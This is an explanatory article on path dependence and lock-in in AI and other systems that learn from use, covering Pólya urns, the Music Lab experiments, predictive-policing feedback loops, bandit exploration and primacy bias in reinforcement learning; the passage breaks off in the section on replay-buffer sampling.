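# Path dependence and early lock-in in AI systems that keep learning from use

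## How a deployed system learns from use, and why its first inputs might count for more

Some AI systems keep changing after release. For example, a company retrains its coding assistant on the suggestions that programmers accept, a chatbot keeps notes about its user, and an automated agent looks up how it handled a similar job before. Path dependence, a term from economics, means that a system's long-run state depends on the history of its inputs, including their order or early accidents. When path dependence is strong, two copies of a product released on the same day to similar people can end up behaving differently only because different people used them first.

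First inputs are also seldom typical. Testers, enthusiasts and the developer's own staff usually use a system before the general public does, when it has little else to learn from. Their influence may last, or newer data may outweigh it. When early inputs influence the outcome more than later ones, the effect is called primacy, and the reverse is called recency. Both happen in AI systems, and which one to expect depends partly on where a system keeps what it has learned and partly on whether its own behaviour shapes what it learns next.

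### Where use leaves a trace

Retraining changes the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that turn an input into an output. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on what its users do. Software on the user's side turns interactions into a training signal, which the company uses to produce a new checkpoint every five hours. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that the company can deploy or restore. A change in the weights affects everyone who uses the model. It is also hard to remove one programmer's influence, because training on that person's reactions changes the same weights as training on everyone else's. A reset can remove it by returning some or all of a system's weights or memory to an earlier or fresh state, but this also discards whatever else the system learned in between.

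Persistent memory is text that the system keeps between sessions and adds to the model's prompt, the text a language model reads before it answers. It doesn't change the model's weights. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT can save a short note that a user is vegetarian and use it in later conversations. The user can read and delete the note. A mistaken note usually affects one person, though it may influence every conversation that person has.

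A retrieval store is a searchable collection of records from which a system fetches those most similar to the current task. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for instance, can search a user's earlier conversations and bring passages from them into the current one. A record affects the system's work only when a search retrieves it, so an early record can go unused for months and then influence an answer. If the system also saves its new work in the store, it will eventually draw on records that were themselves based on earlier records.

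Notes and stored records are separate entries, so simple arithmetic is a fair guide to how much the early ones count. The influence of early inputs on weights is harder to predict. Earlier training can reduce a network's ability to learn new data, known as loss of plasticity, which favours early inputs. But training on new data can also cause a sharp loss of earlier learning, known as catastrophic forgetting, which gives the most recent inputs more influence.

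### Order, feedback and lock-in

An order effect is a difference in outcome when the same inputs arrive in a different order. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the inputs it later learns from. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to confuse them because both let early events matter. If an engineer trains two copies of a network on the same thousand documents in different orders, any difference between the copies beyond the ordinary noise of training is an order effect. There is no feedback loop, because the documents were fixed in advance. A bookshop that promotes its best-selling title has a feedback loop even if it ranks titles only by total sales, which are the same whatever order the customers bought in.

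*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) uses "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", for processes that depend on past events but not on their order, and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter. Most writers use "path dependence" for both. The wider sense suits a deployed AI system better, because its operator first wants to know whether the effects of an early accident last, and then by which mechanism.

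Page also distinguished history's effect on the next outcome from its effect on the long-run pattern. If two political parties alternate at the top of the ballot, last year's order determines this year's, but over time each party is first half the time, regardless of which started. A theorem from probability generalizes this. A system has a single long-run distribution of outcomes, regardless of its early history, if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. Anyone who claims that early inputs matter permanently therefore has to show which condition fails. Perhaps the rules change, the set of states keeps growing, or some states have no way back. Page adds that, in practice, the effects of early history can take so long to fade that the theorem's prediction is meaningless.

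*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which grew out of an inventor's attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States could not have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then teachers of the new method of touch typing taught it on that layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the engineering reason for it. David points out that manufacturers could switch layouts cheaply but trained typists could not, so manufacturers adapted their machines to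 the typists.

Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the mechanism. Puffert's encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version. Half of all adopters prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. While the two are close, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead wanders like a tally of coin flips. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. From an even start, this takes about 440 adopters on average, so the decisive accident need not come at the beginning. An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, explains why such accidents don't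 cancel out. With increasing returns, the random walk has absorbing barriers and stops when it hits one, whereas with diminishing returns the barriers reflect it and small events average away.

Lock-in is a state that persists even when later evidence against it arrives in normal amounts. It differs from path dependence. A chatbot that recorded a wrong note about a user in its first conversation may act on it for years, which is path dependence, but it isn't lock-in if one sentence of correction removes the note. Lock-in can also occur without path dependence. Page describes an urn whose rules favour brown balls so heavily that brown fills practically the whole urn in every possible history. Late maroon balls don't change that outcome, and early accidents don't affect it either.

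Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that path dependence is easy to find and mostly harmless, but that it is very hard to establish that it led to a bad outcome people could feasibly have recognised and avoided. They counted QWERTY among the unproven cases. The same caution applies to AI systems that learn from use. If a coding assistant still prefers tabs to spaces because its first hundred users did, that is path dependence, but nobody is obviously worse off.

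### Two averages without primacy

Learning rules that lack primacy help show what it adds. Suppose a writing assistant learns one number, how strongly to lean towards short answers. Each user's reaction counts as 1 if it favours short answers and 0 if it favours long ones.

The simplest rule takes the mean of all reactions so far. After 1,000 reactions, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so their order doesn't matter. The first reaction's weight shrinks with each new one and always equals that of the others. The mean does change more at the start, because the second reaction can move it by up to half the range of possible values, and the thousandth by at most a thousandth of that range. Someone who watched only the first day might mistake these early swings for primacy.

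An exponential average, unlike a plain mean, gives older reactions gradually less weight. At a rate of 0.01, the new state is 0.99 times the old state plus 0.01 times the latest reaction. Each later step multiplies an old reaction's weight by 0.99, so the weight halves about every 69 steps and falls to about 1/23,000 of its original value after a thousand. Order therefore matters a great deal even without a feedback loop, and the most recent reactions count most.

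Neither rule can explain why a product's first users would keep shaping it. Their influence lasts only if something makes later inputs resemble earlier ones.

### Pólya's urn

The standard model of such a process is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s, partly to describe how infectious disease spreads. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. For the writing assistant, red balls stand for short answers and black balls for long ones. The assistant picks a style in proportion to how often it has used that style before, then counts its own pick as more evidence for that style.

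If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. As the urn fills, the share of red changes less with each draw and converges to a limit. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that this limit is itself random. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One urn might settle at 12% red and another at 71%, under identical rules. Pemantle notes that researchers in other fields keep rediscovering the effect, which economists named "lock-in".

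One can work out how early the matter is decided. Imagine a great many such urns and measure the spread of their final shares by its variance, which is 1/12. After n draws the variance of their current shares is n/(12(n + 2)). The ratio of the two, n/(n + 2), is the part of the final spread that the first n draws have already settled:

| Draws so far | Part of the final variance already settled |
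|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 198 | 99% |

Forcing the outcome of a single draw also shows strong primacy. The final share of red averages 2/3 if the first draw is forced to be red and 1/3 if it is forced to be black. Forcing red rather than black at the hundredth draw changes the average final share by only 1/102, or about one percentage point.

The urn nevertheless has no order effect. Page works through a history of three maroon draws and one brown. If the maroon draws come first, the probability of the sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. If the brown draw comes first, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20, and the urn ends up with the same contents. Shuffling a finished record changes nothing because the contents depend only on how many times each color was drawn. Changing the first draw does lead to a different record, because the later draws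 respond to it, and this feedback is the only reason early draws count for more.

One remedy is to start with more balls. With 50 of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share falls from 0.29 to 0.05, so about 19 urns in 20 end between 40% and 60% red. It takes 100 draws instead of 2 to settle half the variance. This is the case for a warm-up period, in which a system gathers or receives varied data before its own choices steer its learning. But the result depends on the starting mix. An urn that starts with 80 red and 20 black balls will stay close to 80% red just as firmly.

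Pólya's urn allows any split, whereas the keyboard market ended with a single winner. David therefore compared QWERTY to a generalised urn with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share goes to 100%. In Pemantle's example, you draw three balls, putting each one back, and add one ball of the majority colour. When 60% of the balls are red, the chance of adding a red one is 64.8%, compared with 60% in Pólya's urn. Repeating that slight exaggeration drives every urn to all red or all black in the limit. A recommender that picks options in proportion to their past success is like Pólya's urn, but what can look like a small engineering change, leaning further towards the current favourite, makes it like the majority urn.

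### Outside additions and stores of fixed size

Few deployed systems learn only from their own outputs. Suppose a fraction e of the balls added to the urn come from outside, half of them red and half black, whatever the urn contains. If the urn's share of red is above one half, the balls added by the loop match that share on average and leave it unchanged, while the outside balls pull it back toward one half. As the urn grows, an early deviation therefore shrinks in proportion to the urn's size raised to the power −e.

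| Outside fraction e | Growth needed to halve an early deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 0.1 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | more than 10^30-fold |

In the limit, this urn has no path dependence, because every history leads to one half. In practice, however, an AI product with 10% independent evidence would need a thousand times its early data to lose half of its early tilt, and a product with 1% would never lose that much.

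An older model by Bernard Friedman behaves in the same way. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the urn still tends to one half, which Pemantle remarks that people find counterintuitive. But those numbers correspond to an e of about 0.002, so the urn would have to grow more than 10^150-fold to halve a deviation. In 1965 the statistician David Freedman found a threshold at an e of one half. Below it, early deviations outlast the noise from later draws, while above it the noise swamps them.

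Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, studied a mixture of the two urns in which each step follows Friedman's rule with probability p and Pólya's rule otherwise. They proved that for any positive p, however small, the share converges to one half. They also simulated the mixture with p at 0.05, adding one ball of each colour on the Friedman steps, and compared the spread of outcomes after 2,000 and 20 million draws. The shares were moving towards one half, but very slowly. This mixture has an e of about 0.095, so by the power law, a ten-thousand-fold increase in the number of draws shrinks an early deviation by a factor of only about 2.4.

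The argument holds even if the outside additions are not split evenly between colors. If 70% of them are red, the urn's share of red approaches 70%, so even a small but steady supply of independent evidence determines the outcome in the long run. Operators can supply some of this evidence through forced exploration, in which the system sometimes acts against its own ranking to test options it would otherwise miss.

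All these urns grow without limit, but many memories cannot, because prompts have a maximum length and storage costs money. A limited memory can be modelled as a store of 100 entries that at every step copies one entry at random and deletes another at random. Population geneticists call this the Moran process. The number of red entries drifts up or down by one at a time, and if it reaches zero, copying cannot bring red back. Eventually all the entries are the same colour. If the store starts half red, this takes about 0.69 times the square of its size in steps, or about 6,900 steps for 100 entries.

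In the Moran store, unlike in Pólya's urn, an early change affects the outcome no more than the same change made later. Red's chance of taking over always equals its current share, so going from 50 red entries out of 100 to 51 raises that chance from 50% to 51%, whether it happens at the first step or the five-thousandth. The winner still depends on the whole sequence of steps. And because nothing arrives from outside, everything in the final store descends from a single original entry.

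### Three tests

These mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, so an investigator needs ways to tell them apart in a real system.

To test whether order matters, researchers can give the same inputs to several fresh copies of a system in different random orders. Training has randomness of its own, so they check whether these copies differ by more than copies that received the inputs in the same order. Swapping the early and late blocks of inputs then shows which block has more influence. One copy learns from block A and then block B, and another learns from B and then A. The effect is called primacy if each copy ends up resembling its first block, and recency if each resembles its last. An exponential average with a rate of 0.01 shows recency. After two blocks of 100 inputs, the last block carries 63% of the weight, the first carries 23%, and the starting value carries the rest.

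The third test measures lock-in. It counts how much contrary evidence it takes to reverse the state, and whether that number grows as the system ages. Here are the results for a system that currently stands at 80% red and receives only black until it reaches 50%:

| Learning rule | Shuffle the recorded inputs | Swap early and late blocks | Black inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | No change | No change | 600 after 1,000 inputs, 6,000 after 10,000 |
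| Exponential average, rate 0.01 | Outcome changes | Late block wins | 47 at any age |
| Pólya urn | No change | No change | 600 at 1,000 balls, 6,000 at 10,000 |
| Store of 100, random deletion | Outcome changes | Late block wins | About 47 at any age |

Whether 600 contrary inputs amount to lock-in depends on how often inputs arrive. A service that receives thousands of reactions a day would get that many within hours, while a personal assistant that receives three corrections a week would need almost four years. The urn resists change because it already holds so much. The fixed store stays uniform only while it copies itself, and it changes quickly once outside entries replace those copies.

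The equal-weight average and the Pólya urn have identical rows, although the urn has strong primacy and the average has none. They differ because the urn's outputs affect its later inputs, and replaying recorded inputs removes that feedback. Detecting the feedback's effect requires starting several fresh copies of a system, letting each one's outputs feed its own later inputs, and comparing where they settle. The log of a single deployment isn't enough. Pemantle explains that, given the urn's final share of red, its draws are distributed exactly like independent tosses of a coin with that bias. The history of an urn that happened to settle at 80% red is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the history of a public that preferred red 80% of the time all along.

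## Music charts and police patrol maps built from their own results

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared several copies of a music chart, each with its own feedback loop. The charts showed visitors download counts and used no AI. A decade later, researchers found a more severe version of this loop in models of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol those places.

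### Eight charts that started from zero

The experiment, known as Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. A fifth of them formed an independent group and saw only the names of bands and songs. The software divided the rest among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The team ran the experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with about 700 people in each world each time. The first version showed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads.

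The independent group's downloads measured quality, meaning a song's appeal to people who can't see what others chose. All eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than that group. A song's market share also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the page ranked songs by popularity. Even so, Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible.

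These were small markets. In the first version, the average song received about 57 listens and 17 downloads per world, so a handful of early downloads could put a song well ahead. To find out whether such leads lasted, van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. He then calculated how closely the song ranking in each half matched the quality ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Averaged over the eight worlds, his figures come to:

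| Version | Earlier half | Later half | Independent listeners, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. With songs in random order, the final match was almost as close as that of same-sized samples from the independent group, so the effects of early accidents had mostly faded. With the ranked chart, a gap remained. In the one world that moved away from quality, a song that was unremarkable elsewhere beat, in both halves, the song that came first in all seven other worlds.

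The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Salganik and colleagues compared market shares, while van de Rijt compared the order of the songs. A chart can rank songs in roughly the right order and still exaggerate the top song's lead, by different amounts in different worlds.

### Why most false leads shrink

Salganik and Watts tried a harsher test in 2008, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*. After a start-up period, they turned the chart upside down in two worlds, so that the most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that the better song in each pair gained ground in every case where the swap had favoured the worse one. By the second half of the visitors, the song that had been moved from first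 place to last was already ahead of the one that replaced it, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

Under Van de Rijt's condition for lock-in, a false lead lasts only if newcomers choose the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to popularity, 55% of it will choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so fewer people in the following group choose it, and so on until A falls behind. Pólya's urn is exactly at the boundary of this condition, so an early accident there neither grows nor fades on average.

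To watch the whole process, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them seven either-or questions about matters such as wallpaper, music and film stars running for president. People who saw no vote counts chose the less popular answer between 31% and 41% of the time. Others saw counts that began with fake votes, about 93% of them for that answer. The fake votes influenced the first 100 of these people, who chose it about half the time. But that was far below 93%, so the lead shrank, and the more popular answer ended up with the majority on all seven questions.

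### Patrols that find crime where they look

Everyone in that experiment saw both answers. A police force, in contrast, learns little about unreported crime in places where it doesn't patrol.

PredPol, an American company, sold forecasting software of the same name that adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each area has a background rate of crime, and every recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast:

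λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of a past incident, θ is the number of further incidents each one is expected to trigger, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. According to one explanation relayed in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and pick up an earthquake wherever it happens.

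*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates crime data into incidents that residents report, for example by calling the police after a burglary, and incidents that officers discover on patrol. Residents can report a crime wherever the patrols are, but officers discover crime only in the areas the map selects for patrol.

Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The model optimistically assumes that the officer finds crime at the area's true rate.

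If both areas have the same crime rate, this is Pólya's urn, except that nothing changes on days without a discovery. The split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts, and the system never learns that the areas have equal rates. If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share tends to 100%, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

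Unequal crime rates eventually produce a runaway that doesn't depend on the early data, but this can take an extremely long time. In this urn, B's count grows roughly as A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of B's crime rate to A's. If the record starts with 80 incidents in A and 20 in B, A's count has to grow about a million-fold before B catches up. Over any realistic period, most patrols would go to A, the area with less crime, because of how the record began.

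Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study of PredPol. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with the runner-up (379) and with a randomly chosen area (7). Survey-based estimates of drug use implied that the top area should get 56.7% of patrols against the runner-up and 61.0% against the random area. When the urn was updated only with discovered incidents, the top area ended up with 100% of patrols in both comparisons. This happened even with forgetting, which gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. The runs demonstrate the runaway, but because the top area also had the highest estimated drug use, they can't separate the effect of the early record from that of a real difference in drug use.

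Reported incidents restrain the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. The patrol share then settles at the point where it equals the area's share of new records. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula in the paper gives these results:

| Weight on reported incidents | Long-run patrol share of the area with more crime |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
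| 100% | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports reduce the error without removing it. In the table, even a weight of one tenth on reports prevents a complete runaway. With equal weights, the formula gives Oakland's top area 60% of patrols instead of 56.7% against the runner-up, and 66% instead of 61% against the random area.

### Discounting what the patrols find

The correction removes the effect of patrolling one area more often than another. If the map sends the officer to A 90% of the time, 90% of discovered incidents will come from A even when both areas have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

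In general, if p is the chance of patrolling A, the filter keeps an incident from A with probability 1 − p and one from B with probability p. The chance of adding a record from A is then p × λ_A × (1 − p), and for B it is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both include p(1 − p), so the records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, λ_A to λ_B, and the patrols converge to that ratio. Reported incidents do not need to be filtered this way. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

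The filter works on the data that goes into the software, so a police force could use it without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times. Without the filter, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run. With it, they stayed around the correct ratio but were still very noisy.

Some of that noise arises because the filter discards data. When patrols are split 90 to 10 between two equally affected areas, it discards 82% of discovered incidents. If all patrols go to one area, it discards everything found there and the other area supplies nothing, so the method needs some patrols in every area. It also assumes that discovered and reported incidents follow the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution may therefore fail.

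### The vendor's reply and later simulations

PredPol's founders replied with data from a field trial. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argued that most such systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and assault, rather than arrests. Their trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013 and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side. Random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes.

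The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the rate of arrests per crime stayed the same in two divisions and fell in the third. Brantingham and colleagues were less optimistic about systems that use data on arrests, or on crimes that police record at their own discretion.

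The trial is good evidence about the immediate effect of the maps, but it was very unlikely to detect a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so both used the same growing crime record, and any slow distortion of that record would have affected both. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, also point out that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use of the maps.

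In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered the argument about reported crime by noting that the Oakland data already included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest, and that residents of some neighbourhoods report more crime than others. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that supports the second point. The simulation used only crimes that victims reported, and it predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting rates. This error arises without any feedback, so giving less weight to incidents that police discover can't correct it.

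In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (2022), Chapman, Grylls and colleagues scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and still got feedback loops. They blamed the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues object that only the ten top-ranked areas received patrols, so a shortage of police could have produced the same hot spots. They add that no hot spots formed once Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. The urn model also predicts hot spots from random data when areas have equal crime rates.

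Semsar and colleagues then simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older practice of sending officers wherever past crime was highest. Both methods had feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the Oakland study had found. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the city and its records.

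All of these loops occurred in simulations. It is harder to tell what happened on real streets, because a map can distort the record only if officers follow it. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) could not establish whether officers had spent their free patrol time in the areas that PredPol recommended.

### Two options and a short trial

The officer in the urn model still visits the lower-ranked area now and then, but a system that always picks the current leader may never go back to an option that has fallen behind. Suppose a news app can show one of two articles. Article A satisfies 60% of readers and article B satisfies 50%, but the app doesn't know this. It shows each article once, then always shows the one with the better average so far.

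A fails its only trial and B succeeds in 20% of runs (0.4 × 0.5). A's average is then 0, and B's stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the app never shows A again. If both articles fail at first and the app chooses at random until one succeeds, B succeeds first in 45% of those runs. In total, the app abandons A for good in at least 29% of runs.

The obvious remedy is a warm-up period with many trials of each article:

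| Warm-up trials of each article | B is ahead | A's average is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 21% | 13% |
| 100 | 7% | under 2% |

B is no less likely to be ahead after 20 trials than after one, because half of the single-trial runs end in a tie. But its lead after 20 trials is less likely to become permanent. As the app keeps showing B, B's average approaches its true value of 50%. If A's recorded average is above 50%, B's average eventually drops below it and the app shows A again. The app can abandon A permanently only if bad luck has pushed A's average below 50%.

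Smaller differences need much longer warm-ups. The random error in each average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the gap between the articles roughly quadruples the trials needed. If B satisfies 50% of readers, these are the approximate numbers that reduce its chance of being ahead to 7%:

| A's success rate | Trials of each article |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100 |
| 55% | 430 |
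| 52% | 2,800 |
| 51% | 11,000 |

A longer warm-up prevents the largest mistakes first, because the options that differ most in value are the quickest to tell apart. But it can't correct errors that remain after it ends or account for later changes in readers' tastes.

Forced exploration can do both. If the app picks an article at random for 5% of readers, each article gets at least 2.5% of the views. If A did badly early on by chance, it therefore gets another 100 trials within about 4,000 readers, and its average eventually recovers. Once A leads, the app loses about 2.5 satisfied readers per 1,000 by still showing B at random, compared with 100 per 1,000 if it were stuck with B. The app can explore less as it learns, provided the total number of random trials keeps growing without limit. Police could similarly send a few patrols to areas chosen at random, which would also give the filter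 some data from everywhere.

### Recommenders and the cost of being unseen

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products a user sees, face this problem with every new item because it has no record yet. Engineers call this a cold start. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* notes that recommenders often use downloads or follower counts as a stand-in for quality, which is hard to measure directly. This works if good items become popular early.

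An item that starts badly may lose only viewers, or it may also lose the approval of those who see it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) separated these two effects in the Music Lab data. Other people's choices affected which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This suggests that a recommender should use downloads per listen, as the news app does with its averages, instead of total downloads. It would still need to explore to get enough listens to estimate that rate.

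The rule used to rank songs also matters. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* reports simulations of Music Lab under several ranking rules. In one setting, under a rule called performance ranking, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others, even though simulated listeners could see what was popular. The best songs may take much longer to reach the top in a market left to itself. Krumme told MIT News that the time depends on the particular market.

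Van de Rijt also tested what happens when popularity controls what people can see. In an extra condition, each newcomer saw only the answers picked by two randomly chosen predecessors. If both had picked the same answer, the software recorded it automatically. With a fake lead of 93%, both predecessors would have picked the leading answer about 86% of the time, and only 13% of newcomers would get a real choice. The less-liked answer locked in on two of the seven questions, where people with a real choice picked it 54% and 55% of the time. On the other five, most people still picked the better-liked answer, so the less-liked one did not lock in.

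Most charts and product lists restrict people much less. Van de Rijt suggests that better songs could recover in Music Lab's ranked list because neighbouring places get almost equal attention, so a song can overtake its rivals one at a time. A song in fiftieth place can't climb this way in a feed that shows only its top few items.

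## Reinforcement-learning agents that overfit their first experiences

A neural network can fail to learn from evidence that would correct it even when that evidence is in storage, whereas a news app that has stopped showing an article can't collect the evidence that would correct its ranking. Researchers have studied this failure to learn from stored evidence mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Most of the agents described below control simulated robots or play video games.

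Many agents record each step as a transition, which consists of the situation, the action, the reward and what happened next. They store these transitions in a replay buffer. To update its weights, the agent trains on a random batch from the buffer. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new step. A high ratio gets more learning out of each step, which helps when steps are slow or expensive, as with a physical robot. But it also makes the agent train repeatedly on the few transitions it has early in training. If the agent learns to act badly, this creates a feedback loop, because its bad actions shape the next transitions it collects.

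### A hundred transitions and 100,000 updates

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "primacy bias" to an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms later learning. An agent overfits when it matches particular examples so closely that it performs worse elsewhere.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" first tested an extreme case of overfitting to early experience, called heavy priming. The agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the reward they will bring. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally, with one update per step. It had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Adding a penalty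 on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, made almost no difference at any of the eleven strengths tested.

This is lock-in, since new evidence arrived at the normal rate for the whole run. Because of the feedback loop, the agent may have behaved so badly that it never collected anything worth learning from, or its network may have lost the ability to learn.

In a second test, Nikishin and colleagues checked whether the data or the network was at fault. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its buffer of stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the fault lay in the old network. They saw the same thing in a balancing task with rare rewards, where one failing agent had learned nothing from the roughly 2%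 of attempts in its buffer that had reached the goal.

### New weights, old data

If the data is good but the network has learned poorly from it, the obvious remedy is to reset the network. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave some or all of its layers new random weights and kept the buffer. Every 200,000 steps, they reset all layers in SAC and the last three of seven in DrQ, which learns to control robots from images. In SPR, which plays Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps.

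| Algorithm | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, robots | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, robots from images | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

These are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. On the Atari scale, 0 is the score from random play and 1 is a human's score. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000. Leaving out the extremes matters because one game, *Up N Down*, accounts for more than half of the rise in SPR's ordinary mean. Resets lowered the score in 8 of the 26 games.

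The table compares each method at its own best settings, which hides how much the benefit depends on the replay ratio. With the other settings fixed, SAC scored as follows:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seemed to hurt performance, although the confidence intervals overlap. This is probably because the agent had only 200,000 updates to relearn everything before the next reset, compared with 6.4 million at 32 updates per step. Without resets, more training on the same data made the agent steadily worse, so resets helped mainly by making heavy reuse of data worthwhile. In the *cheetah-run* task, however, where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, SAC succeeded consistently without resets, and they brought no major benefit even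 at 32 updates per step.

Recovery after a reset depends on keeping the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, the cheetah agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. The buffer also gives the new network a different first experience, because it starts on hundreds of thousands of varied transitions, whereas the original network started on a few clumsy attempts. Resetting the network to its original initial weights worked as well as giving it new random ones, so unlucky initial weights did not cause the problem.

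### How often old transitions come back

Even when an agent samples uniformly at random from its replay buffer, it draws early transitions more often than later ones, because they are available for longer and the buffer holds few others at the start. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that if the agent draws β transitions at each step, then after N steps it has drawn the one from step t about β × ln(N/t) times.

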